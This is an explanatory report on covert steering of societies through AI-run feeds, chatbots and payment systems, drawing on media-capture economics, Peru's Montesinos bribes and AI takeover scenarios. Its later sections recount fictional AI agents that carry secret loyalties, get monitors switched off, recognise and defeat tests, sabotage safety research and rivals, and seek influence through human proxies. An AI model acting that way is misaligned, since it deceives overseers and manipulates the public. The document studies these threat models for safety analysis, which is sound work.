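# Hidden influence through AI-run media and financial systems

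## What hidden influence through automated channels means

Influence on people's beliefs or choices is hidden when its source or purpose is unknown to them. One example is a newspaper story that a ministry secretly planted. Another is a doctor's advice that a drug company paid for without the patient's knowledge. Such influence travels through channels, the systems by which a society gets its information or moves its money. Software now runs many of these channels. It picks posts for social media feeds, writes chatbot answers, approves or declines card payments, scores loan applications and trades shares. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

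Only a few organisations own the largest of these channels, which raises the question of whether a governing elite (the small group that holds political office, owns the main channels, or both) could use them to influence a whole society without the public knowing, and whether the AI could do so itself. Steering a channel means changing what it shows, says, allows or pays for to serve a principal, the person or group whose interests the system actually serves. The principal may be neither the user nor the company whose name is on the product.

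### How a feed ranks posts

A feed algorithm is the software that chooses and orders what a user of a social platform sees. The platform X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed, and the description that X (2026) gives of it is a fair guide to how such systems work. The software loads the user's recent likes, replies and shares. It gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows, and from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. It throws out duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, muting the author and reporting the post. A weighted sum turns those estimates into one number:

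score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The software makes some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of posts by an author who appears too often, then sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

The weights in a feed's ranking formula act as its editorial policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report minus 50. A post about a school concert has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. An angry post about immigration has chances of 4%, 3% and 0.2%, so it scores 0.04 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.24 and ranks higher, although fewer people would like it. If the company then lowers the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, the concert post drops to 0.07 and the angry post to zero. The order flips without anyone deleting a post or notifying an author.

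X's January 2026 release apparently left out those weights, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published* from Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg. Messing wrote in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that the company's first release, under the Twitter name, looked "highly redacted, incomplete". A slant can also arise without anyone writing it into the code. X has replaced nearly all its hand-written rules with a model that learns from what users do, and Gregor Wiedemann of the Hamburg institute argues that such a model will favour angry and populist content because that content draws reactions. This is an expert's opinion and not a measurement, but the mechanism follows from the formula.

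### How a chatbot arrives at an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a chatbot in stages. They first collect and filter the training data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, developers show it good answers to imitate, and reward or penalise its own answers, often based on human ratings. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, content filters and web access.

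When somebody asks a question, the model receives two more inputs along with it. One is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, which users normally do not see. The other is any text a web search returns. The model uses all of this to build its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a list of candidates weighted by probability.

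A person who wanted to steer the answers could work at any of these points, at very different cost. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, while a system prompt is a page of text. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, adds a less familiar point of entry, the list of probabilities itself. The operator runs a rule that gives each candidate token a score *s*, and applies it with strength λ:

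new probability ∝ old probability × e^(λs)

Suppose the next word in a sentence about a regulation is equally likely to be "protects" or "burdens". If λs is 1.1 for "protects" and zero for "burdens", the odds of "protects" triple, and it comes up three times in four. Both words may be defensible. Over thousands of answers, the rule steers readers towards a regulation's safeguards and away from its costs, without any false statements. Camargo, a consultant, presents this as something operators could do and does not claim that any operator does it for political ends. But some companies already adjust token probabilities at scale to leave a statistical watermark in AI-written text.

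### Which financial decisions software makes

When a customer taps a card, software checks the balance and estimates the risk of fraud before the payment goes through. When someone applies for a loan, a model may estimate the chance of default, and the lender sets the cut-off for approval. Trading programs decide when and how much to buy and sell. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists loan approval and trading among the things AI systems now do with little human involvement, but it covers this in one sentence and gives no figures.

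Shareholder voting is a newer channel for this kind of influence. Firms that invest other people's money usually also vote their shares, on matters such as board members and executive pay, at thousands of company meetings a year. Most large firms have bought voting advice from two companies, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, with more than $7 trillion of client money, dropped both for its American votes in favour of an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ. A company spokesperson told Banking Dive that the switch would be complete in the first quarter of 2026. Torrenzano (2026) argues in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, a commentary in *Fortune*, that the bank "may be quietly installing itself" as the new gatekeeper. The bank's memo describes a more limited role for the software. Private Banker International reports that Proxy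 IQ will analyse data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produce recommendations for portfolio managers. On that account people still decide how to vote, but the advice comes from a single system that the bank controls.

### The disclosure test

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes hidden influence from persuasion and coercion. Someone can influence a decision by changing the options or by changing how the person understands them. Persuasion can do either openly. For example, a manager who wants staff to work late shifts can argue for them or pay overtime. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the coerced person knows what is happening. Manipulation, which the paper defines as hidden influence, affects how a person decides without the person noticing.

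In one example, a man loves martinis but should not drink. Some friends tempt him openly by parading martinis in front of him. Others quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them, and he stays sober. The second group has manipulated him, even though he agrees that he should not drink. When people know that someone is trying to get them to do something, they can weigh that fact in their decision. One test for manipulation is therefore whether the influence would still work if people learned its source and purpose.

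Influence can be hidden even when the automation is not. Chatbot users know that they are talking to a machine and usually know which company made it, but they may not know what a given answer is meant to achieve. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of AI agents that posed as people in a field experiment, calls a deployment covert when users get no reliable disclosure of automation or intent.

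Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden. Robert Noggle's counterexample is Satan tempting Christ, who knew who was tempting him. This report does not need to settle that dispute over the word "manipulation", because it covers only hidden influence. Hidden influence is also broader than online manipulation, which, according to *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), must target and exploit a person's weaknesses. For example, it includes a chatbot regularly leaving out one argument, even though this exploits no particular weakness.

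The test doesn't give a clear answer in two cases. The first is argument, because an argument can be good whoever sent it. Chatbots change minds largely by producing masses of factual claims and reasoning, according to research that *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites, and a reader who found out who had commissioned the claims might still believe some of them. Disclosure would, however, end the reader's trust that nobody had picked the claims for a purpose. The second case is a declined payment, which fails whether or not the payer knows why, so its effect on the payer is closer to coercion. It becomes hidden influence when people draw the wrong conclusion from it, for instance that a struggling newspaper had no paying readers.

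This test helps distinguish hidden influence from related practices. A party advertisement with the party's name on it is open persuasion. Censorship removes content, and it is hidden only if the removal is secret. When a notice says that the authorities have blocked a page, the censorship is open. According to Camargo, censorship sets the chance of a forbidden output to zero, which creates a boundary that people can run into, whereas shifted emphasis leaves every answer possible and changes how often each appears. Governments may want both censorship and shifted emphasis. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) groups monopolising and manipulating channels together as "information control", and draws on earlier scholarship in which authoritarian rulers manipulate information because it costs less than repression.

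Ordinary bias is harder to distinguish from hidden influence. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* reports that several studies find most larger language models lean slightly left on average, with differences between models and between issues. According to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), a model with a lean can attach caveats to one side only, or examine one side's ideas more severely, and a user can hardly tell from a single answer. The paper calls this covert manipulation, which is a strong term for something that perhaps nobody intended. A lean that nobody chose and that regularly benefits no one is ordinary bias. It becomes steering when somebody introduces it to serve a principal, or finds it and keeps it for that reason.

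### An imaginary country

Halvia is an imaginary country of ten million people. Most adults there ask the same chatbot their questions, get their news from the same feed and pay through the same network. In six weeks they will vote on whether to lengthen the president's term from four years to six.

Suppose a chatbot's operator instructs it, through the system prompt, to begin answers about a referendum with political stability and the cost of elections, and then mention concerns. Every answer remains accurate. A feed's ranking system multiplies the scores of posts that link to the No campaign by 0.9, but anyone who looks for those posts can still find them. A payment network makes its fraud check stricter for small donations to the No campaign, so 4% of them fail instead of 1%, and the donors see a message to try again later.

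All three depend on secrecy. If each chatbot answer opened with a note that the president's office had asked for this order of points, many readers would discount the answer. If people learned that the feed was holding back the No campaign, the campaign would probably gain more attention than it had lost from the missing tenth. Donors who knew about the fraud check would stop blaming their cards and find another way to pay.

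Halvians could not tell from any of this who was responsible, and there are four possibilities. The simplest is that the president's office asked the owners to do it, or the owners acted on their own. Small commercial versions of this have already appeared. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, mention reports of mental health support apps whose operators had instructed them to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising.

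Someone can also tamper with the AI system. An engineer with access might edit the system prompt, or a foreign intelligence service might slip chosen text into the training data, which is called data poisoning. In these cases, the owner is deceived along with everyone else.

The hidden influence might come from the AI itself. For example, the model behind the chatbot might also maintain the code of the feed and the fraud check, and adjust all three towards a result that nobody asked it to seek. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call some AI systems a "fourth societal actor", alongside people, the state and enterprises, because the systems make decisions with large consequences. They make no claim about what the systems are, so the label is not evidence that any of them has political aims.

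Finally, it is possible that nobody ordered the influence. In that case, the feed's model has learned that Yes posts draw more replies, and the fraud model has learned that a burst of small payments looks like a thief testing stolen cards. The chatbot's answers follow the order of points in the government press releases that fill its search results. Unplanned effects of this general kind do occur. Srivastav and colleagues cite a version of the model GPT-4o that its developer withdrew because it flattered users to the point of endorsing clearly harmful ideas. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas*, a position paper by He, Qiu and colleagues (2025), argues more broadly that mechanisms of hidden influence are part of the ordinary process of developing AI. The Halvian president gains as much as if he had given the order, so he is the principal even though he did nothing.

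### Four views and four questions

There are roughly four views on hidden influence in countries like Halvia. One is that a small governing elite could steer society through AI it controls, perhaps with the help of a secret loyalty, a disposition trained into the AI to advance one principal's interests without disclosure. Another is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could steer both the public and the elite that believes it is in charge. A third is that institutions that automate their work come to depend less on the public, which gradually loses influence over them without anyone intending it. Sceptics hold that hidden steering would be weak or would fail.

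The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Who is in a position to steer the main channels?
2. Does steering a channel change what people believe and do?
3. Does control of payments, credit and markets add anything that control of information does not already give?
4. Does the steering stay hidden for long enough to matter?

Each camp's case depends on different answers. Those who fear an elite or a misaligned AI must show that someone or something can steer the systems, that this affects people, and that it can stay secret. Those who expect drift don't have to show a conspirator or much persuasion, so their case depends more on the third question. A firm "no" to the second or fourth question would largely support the sceptics' case in Halvia, though it would not by itself answer the worry about drift.

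## The view that a ruling group could steer a society through AI it controls

People who hold this view start from governments that already rule more by managing information than by force. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes rulers who stay in power by convincing citizens that they are competent and public-spirited. They hold elections and talk about growth and public services much as democratic leaders do. Many earlier dictators publicised their brutality to frighten people, but these rulers conceal theirs because visible violence would make them look like bad managers. The paper's examples include Vladimir Putin's Russia, Hugo Chávez's Venezuela and Alberto Fujimori's Peru.

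Guriev and Treisman's *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020) gives a formal model of the mechanism. In the model, citizens can't observe their leader's competence directly, so they infer it from their living standards, state propaganda and what a well-informed minority tells them through independent media. They overthrow him if they conclude that he is incompetent. The leader can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off the minority or equipping the police. He doesn't have to deceive the informed minority if he can stop them from informing everyone else. Polling is consistent with the model. Highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government in democracies, but in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical of it and more aware of censorship.

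To test whether rulers have changed their methods, Guriev and Treisman used more than 950 sources to study leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% of those who started in the 1970s to 16% of those who started in the 2000s. Reporting of abuses has improved, so the real fall may be larger.

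These figures show a move away from open violence, but they do not show that the newer rulers stay in office by managing information. The paper also attributes the change to rising education and international pressure. Rulers may also have a personal motive to avoid violence. Among leaders who left office between 1946 and 2013, 36% of those with no recorded political killings faced exile, prison or death within a year, compared with 86% of those with more than 10,000 killings a year. The paper does not claim that the killings caused this difference, but a cautious autocrat could still conclude that killing fewer people would make him safer after leaving office.

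### What it costs to keep the media quiet

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, work out when a government can afford media capture, which means control of nominally independent media by the people they should hold to account. In their model, a bad politician is in office and every news outlet has proof of it. Each outlet can publish the proof or take a payment to stay silent. If even one publishes, all the voters find out and the politician loses the next election. The politician captures the media if

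n < r / (τ × a)

Here *n* is the number of outlets, *r* is what staying in office is worth to the politician, and *a* is the revenue an outlet would earn by breaking the story alone. The last term, τ (tau), measures how hard it is to get money to an outlet. The politician has to spend τ dollars for every dollar the outlet receives. Courts and anti-corruption laws raise τ, and state ownership lowers it.

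Suppose that Halvia's president values another term at 100 million, that a lone scoop is worth 10 million to an outlet, and that τ is 2. Silencing one outlet then costs 20 million. Silencing three costs 60 million, which is still worth paying. Silencing ten would cost 200 million, so the president pays nobody and all ten publish. The president can buy silence only if there are fewer than 100 / (2 × 10) = 5 outlets.

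Each of the ten outlets costs the full 20 million to silence because each expects the other nine to stay silent. It could then publish the story to the whole audience, and it won't accept less than that audience is worth. If all ten published, they would split the audience, and each would earn only 1 million from the story. If outlets accepted payment based on that smaller share, silencing ten would cost no more than silencing one.

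Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found a pattern that fits the model. Where the state owned more than 30% of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, against 5.2 years elsewhere. Where the top five outlets had more than 75% of the market, the average was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and warn against reading it causally. The cause could run the other way, since a ruler who stays in office longer has more time to take over newspapers.

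The paper predates AI-run channels, but its condition suggests how they could make capture cheaper. The condition depends on how many outlets can reach the public independently. If all ten Halvian newspapers reach their readers through one feed, the feed's owner can shrink the audience for a story without paying any of them. Ten chatbots built on the same language model might all leave out the same fact. If the channel's owner already belongs to the governing elite, no one has to make secret payments, so τ is no longer much of an obstacle.

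The model also leaves out a tactic that would support this view. Its politician can suppress proven facts but cannot slant the coverage, and a slant gives a rival outlet much less to expose than a suppressed scandal does.

### The Peruvian price list

Peru in the 1990s had opposition parties, courts, regular elections and a free press. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Fujimori, bribed people in all of these institutions. He demanded receipts and secretly filmed many of the meetings. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

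| | Typical bribe per month | Total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 (a rough estimate) | A majority, such as three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten of 69 opposition members of Congress (he bought 17) |
| Television owners | About $500,000 to $1.5 million at the three largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

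The last column explains much of the difference in price. If one congressman asked for too much, Montesinos could turn to another. He could not do that with television, because a single popular channel could broadcast what the others had agreed to hide. Besley and Prat's model follows the same logic, which the Peruvian records show in real negotiations. The channels' owners were also richer than judges and politicians, so small sums would not have impressed them.

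In return for $500,000 a month, Channel 2 signed a contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and barred any mention of election candidates without his written approval. Its previous majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, later said he had turned down $19 million. Montesinos rejected a subordinate's suggestion of death threats against Ivcher, saying "We will not be so clumsy." The government stripped Ivcher of his citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television channel, and a compliant judge gave control to friendlier shareholders.

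The bribes show how much Montesinos thought television mattered, but not how many Peruvians it persuaded, and he may have overpaid. Still, he ran a covert system of control behind working democratic institutions, and this is the main support the Peruvian case gives to this view.

It also shows how such a system can fail. Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers. McMillan and Zoido suggest that he thought it too small to matter, or that its owners valued their reputation too highly to sell. In September 2000 an opposition congressman showed reporters a tape that Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N played the tape repeatedly, and activists set up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The channels Montesinos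 had bought then defied him and aired it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

A tape doesn't always bring down a government. When the tape came out in Peru, the economy was already doing badly and Fujimori had just won a blatantly rigged election. In Ukraine, President Leonid Kuchma survived the release of similarly damaging recordings that same year.

### What AI changes

Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people. He met television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and said he timed how long each channel gave to each subject. Tabloid editors wrote headlines to order for $3,000 to $4,000 per front page. Each of these jobs required people who could refuse or tell others about it. If software ranks the news and answers people's questions, a few people with access to it can do the same work.

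*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, argues that rulers in general, even today's dictators, depend on soldiers and officials who can limit what they do. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post named after a powerful Anthropic model, applies the argument to hacking and says that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause targeted political disruption. This is a prediction about what stronger models make possible, and the post does not describe anyone using one for a coup.

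A smaller group also has fewer potential leakers. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is about 20% with 1,600 people (0.999 to the power of 1,600) and 99% with ten.

The 0.1% figure is invented, and some insiders are much more dangerous to the ruling group than others. One trusted bookkeeper brought down Peru's system. An AI system could do the bookkeeping instead, but it might also keep logs, which someone with access could leak.

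AI can also give each person a different message. The evening news that Montesinos bought was the same for every viewer. A chatbot could stress the cost of elections to a Halvian taxpayer and the risk of unrest to a shopkeeper, and neither would see the other's answer. Whether tailored messages persuade people better than a single message is an empirical question, but they could also make opposition harder to organise. McMillan and Zoido argue that citizens rarely act against a government unless each of them expects many others to act. Television helps create that expectation because everyone sees the same scandal and knows that everyone else has seen it. People who each get a private version of events lose that shared knowledge, even if every version is accurate.

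### Three routes to control

The Forethought report on coups covers AI systems that outperform top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It describes three ways a small group could use them: AI workers loyal only to a leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. All three could apply to media and financial systems as well as armies.

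Singular loyalty means that leaders replace staff with AI systems that obey only those leaders. Forethought is mainly concerned with soldiers and officials, since a leader whose forces consist of loyal machines does not need to win over human supporters. In Halvia, a president could replace the state broadcaster's staff with AI that follows the president's orders. Even if everybody knew about this, the president would no longer depend on editors who could resign in protest or call a newspaper.

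Secret loyalty, which the leaders of an AI project could train into a system, is closer to hidden influence. A Halvian ministry could buy an assistant, test it and find nothing wrong, even though the assistant secretly favours the head of the company that made it. Because a trained loyalty is part of the model, it could affect every product built on it, whereas an instruction in a system prompt affects only one product and is easy to remove.

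Somebody could create such a loyalty by retraining the model on examples chosen to produce it. AI Futures Project suggests that a company head could instead edit the internal document that tells developers how the model should behave, so that conflicts between its rules are resolved in his favour, and publish only a summary that leaves this out. It also mentions subliminal learning, in which one model passes some of its preferences to another through training data that seems unrelated to them. Experiments have produced this effect only when both models come from the same base model, and it may not be strong enough to pass on a lasting loyalty.

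With exclusive access, senior officials or company leaders gain power by using a stronger system than anyone else has, and the system needs no hidden disposition. Davidson and colleagues include persuasion among the capabilities that such leaders might keep to themselves. For example, a president's campaign could use a model to plan strategy and test thousands of messages, while the opposition has only the weaker public version. Voters would see ordinary campaign material and would not know how unequal the two sides' tools were.

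The report recommends rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access for several parties to the most capable systems. It also advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would keep *n* above one in the terms of Besley and Prat's model.

Power can also concentrate without a coup. Rose Hadshar argues that AI could gradually erode people's ability to understand the world, which she calls epistemic interference, and that this could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power. Biased AI advisers are one example. Suppose a Halvian union leader asks her assistant whether to call a strike before the referendum. The assistant describes the real legal risks in detail but only briefly mentions that similar strikes have worked, so she decides to wait.

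A biased AI adviser could prevent resistance by discouraging only the few people able to organise it. The public would never see the strike or court case that would otherwise have happened. The people who took the advice would also find it hard to tell that it was slanted, because cautious advice is often good advice.

### A scenario for a quiet takeover

Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, tells a story of how secret loyalties could lead to a dictatorship. The AI Futures Project published it as a variation on its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, which imagines extremely fast AI progress. The story depends on four assumptions:

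1. Developers learn in time how to give AI systems the goals they intend.
2. Checking what goals a system actually has is harder, so nobody catches the plot.
3. One company and one country have a commanding lead.
4. The company's CEO is hungry for power and takes the opportunity.

Kastner admits that the first two are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure they had given it the right ones. He adds that safety researchers at the leading companies tend to be pessimistic about the first.

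In a fictional scenario set in July 2027, the CEO of a company called OpenBrain fears the government will take control of his work. He has private access to a version of Agent-3, the company's model, that never refuses requests and keeps no logs of its conversations. He asks it whether he could secretly make the company's AI systems loyal to himself. It tells him it could do this if somebody switched off certain monitors and gave it access to some databases and computers.

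The CEO goes ahead in August. He already has many administrator permissions and gets the rest from a few submissive employees by telling them he is investigating spies. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's systems on corrupted data. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's published rules, but its real aim is to serve the CEO.

Later that year the government sets up an Oversight Committee, and the CEO is only one of several members. When some of the others consider taking more power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks, which makes it a biased adviser in the sense above. It also passes its loyalty to its successor, Agent-5.

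In early 2028 the committee, with Agent-5 advising it, persuades the government to combine the country's AI computing power in a single project. Rival CEOs are suspicious and get permission to test Agent-5 with their own systems. Agent-5 recognises the tests and defeats them, so the results show no problems.

By late 2028 Agent-5 is in use throughout the economy and the government. It runs or writes the algorithms of most social media sites, and slightly boosts flattering stories about the CEO. It advises almost everyone with ambitions, but gives the CEO and his allies better advice and sometimes sabotages his rivals. An ally of the CEO wins the presidential election. Over the following years the CEO replaces the president's advisers with his own people, until he is making the president's decisions.

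The team's guesses for the probability of a CEO using AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming humanity avoids a takeover by AI itself. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50% would halve these figures, to between 1% and 10%, to get an overall probability. The guesses cover any way a CEO might become dictator, and the team would give higher ones if small groups counted as well. Kastner reposted *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* on a forum, where he described it as one plausible story among a few that seemed about equally likely to him.

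### Which step carries the most weight

The plot depends most on the retraining in August 2027. Without it, the Oversight Committee would really control the AI, and the CEO would have one vote on the committee. AI Futures Project also calls the weak monitoring and security key to his success. These weaknesses are fairly ordinary. A single executive can collect permissions, and employees grant them without asking many questions. If the company had required people from separate teams to approve any change to the monitors, the CEO would have had to recruit accomplices who understood what he was doing, which is closer to the problem Montesinos faced. Kastner thinks a suitably concerned government could prevent this kind of takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

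Next, the CEO needs the government to shut down his competitors. While competing AI systems exist, Agent-5 can't do much in the outside world without giving itself away. One of them could expose it, as Channel N exposed Montesinos, who had to pay every large channel for the same reason. Kastner accepts that a takeover would be harder if several companies stayed close together.

Social media plays a small part in the story. By the time Agent-5 starts promoting the CEO, he has held what Kastner calls "an essentially winning position" for more than a year. The scenario gives no reason to think that a steered feed could put someone in power by itself. A reader who commented on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation of this kind could multiply the odds of dictatorship by more than ten. If those odds started at 1 in 1,000, they would rise to no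 more than about 1 in 100. The commenter called this a low-confidence guess and said that shifting politics through feeds might be much easier than it seemed.

A more modest version of the view requires neither superhuman AI nor a dictator. Halvia's president only wants to win a referendum, the owners of the main chatbot and feed want the same, and a handful of engineers can make the changes. This version has better historical support than Kastner's, because Montesinos did something similar with television, though at greater expense and with many more accomplices. Halvia's president would still need to worry about the engineers and about an independent channel that people trust.

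Kastner's CEO also cannot inspect the goals of the AI he has made loyal to himself, a problem Montesinos did not have. AI Futures Project points out that events would look basically the same from the outside if the AI were only using him and planned to turn on him later.

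## The view that the AI could steer the society and its rulers

An AI that was only using Kastner's CEO would be steering him along with everybody else. People who hold this view fear that a governing elite could believe it controls the feeds, chatbots and payment systems while a misaligned AI uses them for something the elite never asked for. The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems run the main channels or advise the people who do.
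2. These systems have goals of their own, which their developers did not intend.
3. Copies of the same model act alike, so they can push several channels in one direction without a human organiser.
4. The rulers learn about their society through those same channels.

Suppose Halvia's president asks the AI that runs the feed to steer it towards a Yes vote, and the AI does so. It also promotes posts in favour of a law that would hand the tax office's work to the same AI. To find out whether the law is popular, the president looks at the feed and asks his assistant to summarise public opinion. Both show strong support. He signs the law believing that he is following the public, while the public assumes it was his idea.

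### Why rulers are exposed

Heads of government mostly read other people's summaries of longer reports. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that human supervision can become a rubber stamp when a machine supplies "the framing, alternatives, and default recommendation". A minister who chooses from a list of three options makes a decision, but whoever wrote the list has already ruled out every other option.

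AI companies show how this can happen, because they have handed much of their own work to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes the result. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these records, and staff read about 50. Staff can't tell from those 50 what the filter left out, though it may well have picked the right ones.

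Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic trial on research decisions, in which each AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option. The people it advised chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the agents did not cause all of the 86%.

Experience may not protect people much. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years of experience, yet the false prices swayed them as much as they swayed undergraduates. The students admitted the influence, while the professionals largely denied it.

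Steering rulers also means swaying fewer people. An AI might have to sway hundreds of thousands of Halvians, who can compare what they have seen, to change the referendum result, but only the president and a few ministers to change government policy. It could sway each of them in private conversation, through an assistant that has read years of their correspondence. In a comment on his scenario, Kastner tentatively suggested that an AI might not need superhuman political skill to do this, because it could combine the skill of the best human politicians with other advantages, such as detailed knowledge of what everyone involved wants and knows.

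Rulers have defences that most voters lack. A president can send someone to the provinces, commission a poll on paper or keep advisers who compete to prove each other wrong. An AI adviser may also leave him better informed. The danger is greatest for a ruler who has let his other sources of information lapse, and a ruler who has silenced the press has lost one of the best. In Guriev and Treisman's model, the informed minority threatens the leader because it could tell the public the truth, but the same people could also have informed him.

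### Persuading a few people instead of millions

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend held that power is mostly an efficient market, in which easy ways to gain it are soon used. He also said that society adapts to new tricks, whereas a computer can be fine one minute and hacked the next.

The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had each taken over a country, so a superintelligent AI could choose people with similar ambitions and help them. It could back many human proxies without having to pick the winner in advance, concentrate on those who made progress, and wait for a crisis, as Lenin did.

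Using many proxies raises both the chance of success and the chance of exposure. In an invented example, if each proxy has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, a hundred proxies give an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. If each also has a 1% chance of exposing the scheme, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The AI could reduce that risk by not telling the proxies what they are part of.

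The essay names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious early targets and argues that they are easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and to think highly of what they helped create. An AI with one of them on its side would not need a mass following. It could hide spyware in the code that software developers almost everywhere write with these companies' models, and it could talk directly to the companies' chatbot users.

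The essay cites "AI psychosis", in which some users damage their own lives on behalf of a chatbot persona, as evidence that AI can already win people over. It concedes that these users are probably more mentally ill than average. A chief executive with lawyers, a board and rivals is much harder to win over.

The historical examples also support the argument less than they seem to. Many people with Lenin's ambitions failed. Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they took power, so their cases provide little evidence about whether someone behind them could have stayed hidden. One reader of the essay argued that evolution has shaped people for persuasion far more than for mathematics, so AI may surpass them at mathematics long before it does at persuasion, but admitted that language models already seem somewhat persuasive.

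### How the idea developed

An earlier essay, *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), made a more modest claim about software that could make propaganda more effective, including news feeds, chatbots and "coaches" that advise a user on how to win someone over. Kokotajlo expected these tools to improve gradually and defences to improve as well, so that the overall shift "isn't huge".

He still thought small gains mattered, and gave the example of an idea that spreads 10% more effectively. If each listener passes a message on to one other person, the number of new listeners stays the same each round, but if each passes it on to 1.1 others on average, that number is 6.7 times as large after 20 rounds.

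The essay's subtitle was "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. Kokotajlo later called this wording a mistake, but he would still count it as an unusual kind of AI takeover if people used persuasion tools on themselves and became ever more devoted to whatever the tools promoted, even if people did all the planning. One reader asked why AI systems without goals would want to take over at all.

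Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had already suggested that such goals might come from training, which tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.

Christiano did not know how common influence-seeking systems would be. Many goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intend is more specific. But training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on roughly the right behaviour before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by seeking influence.

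In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems would begin by being useful, for example by making sensible policy recommendations so that more people consulted them. Once they could outthink people, only other automated systems could police them, and training might make those seek influence too. Leaders might find that they had formal authority but no real control. Military commanders could give an order and see the automated institutions beneath them fail to carry it out, and their attempts to respond could fail in the same way.

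*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, turned these concerns into a detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. Training rewards the company's AI, Agent-4, for succeeding at tasks, but outside a narrow area the training can't distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with goals that differ from OpenBrain's. Its copies act as a collective that tries to preserve itself and gain influence, though no single copy resists being shut down. Agent-4 also runs much of OpenBrain's daily work, including its cybersecurity.

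Agent-3, a weaker model that monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its results on some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Researchers write a memo, which a whistleblower leaks. A new Oversight Committee must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. The committee has only circumstantial evidence, because Agent-4 recognises many of the tests and behaves well in them, and so controls what the committee knows about it without controlling the newspapers.

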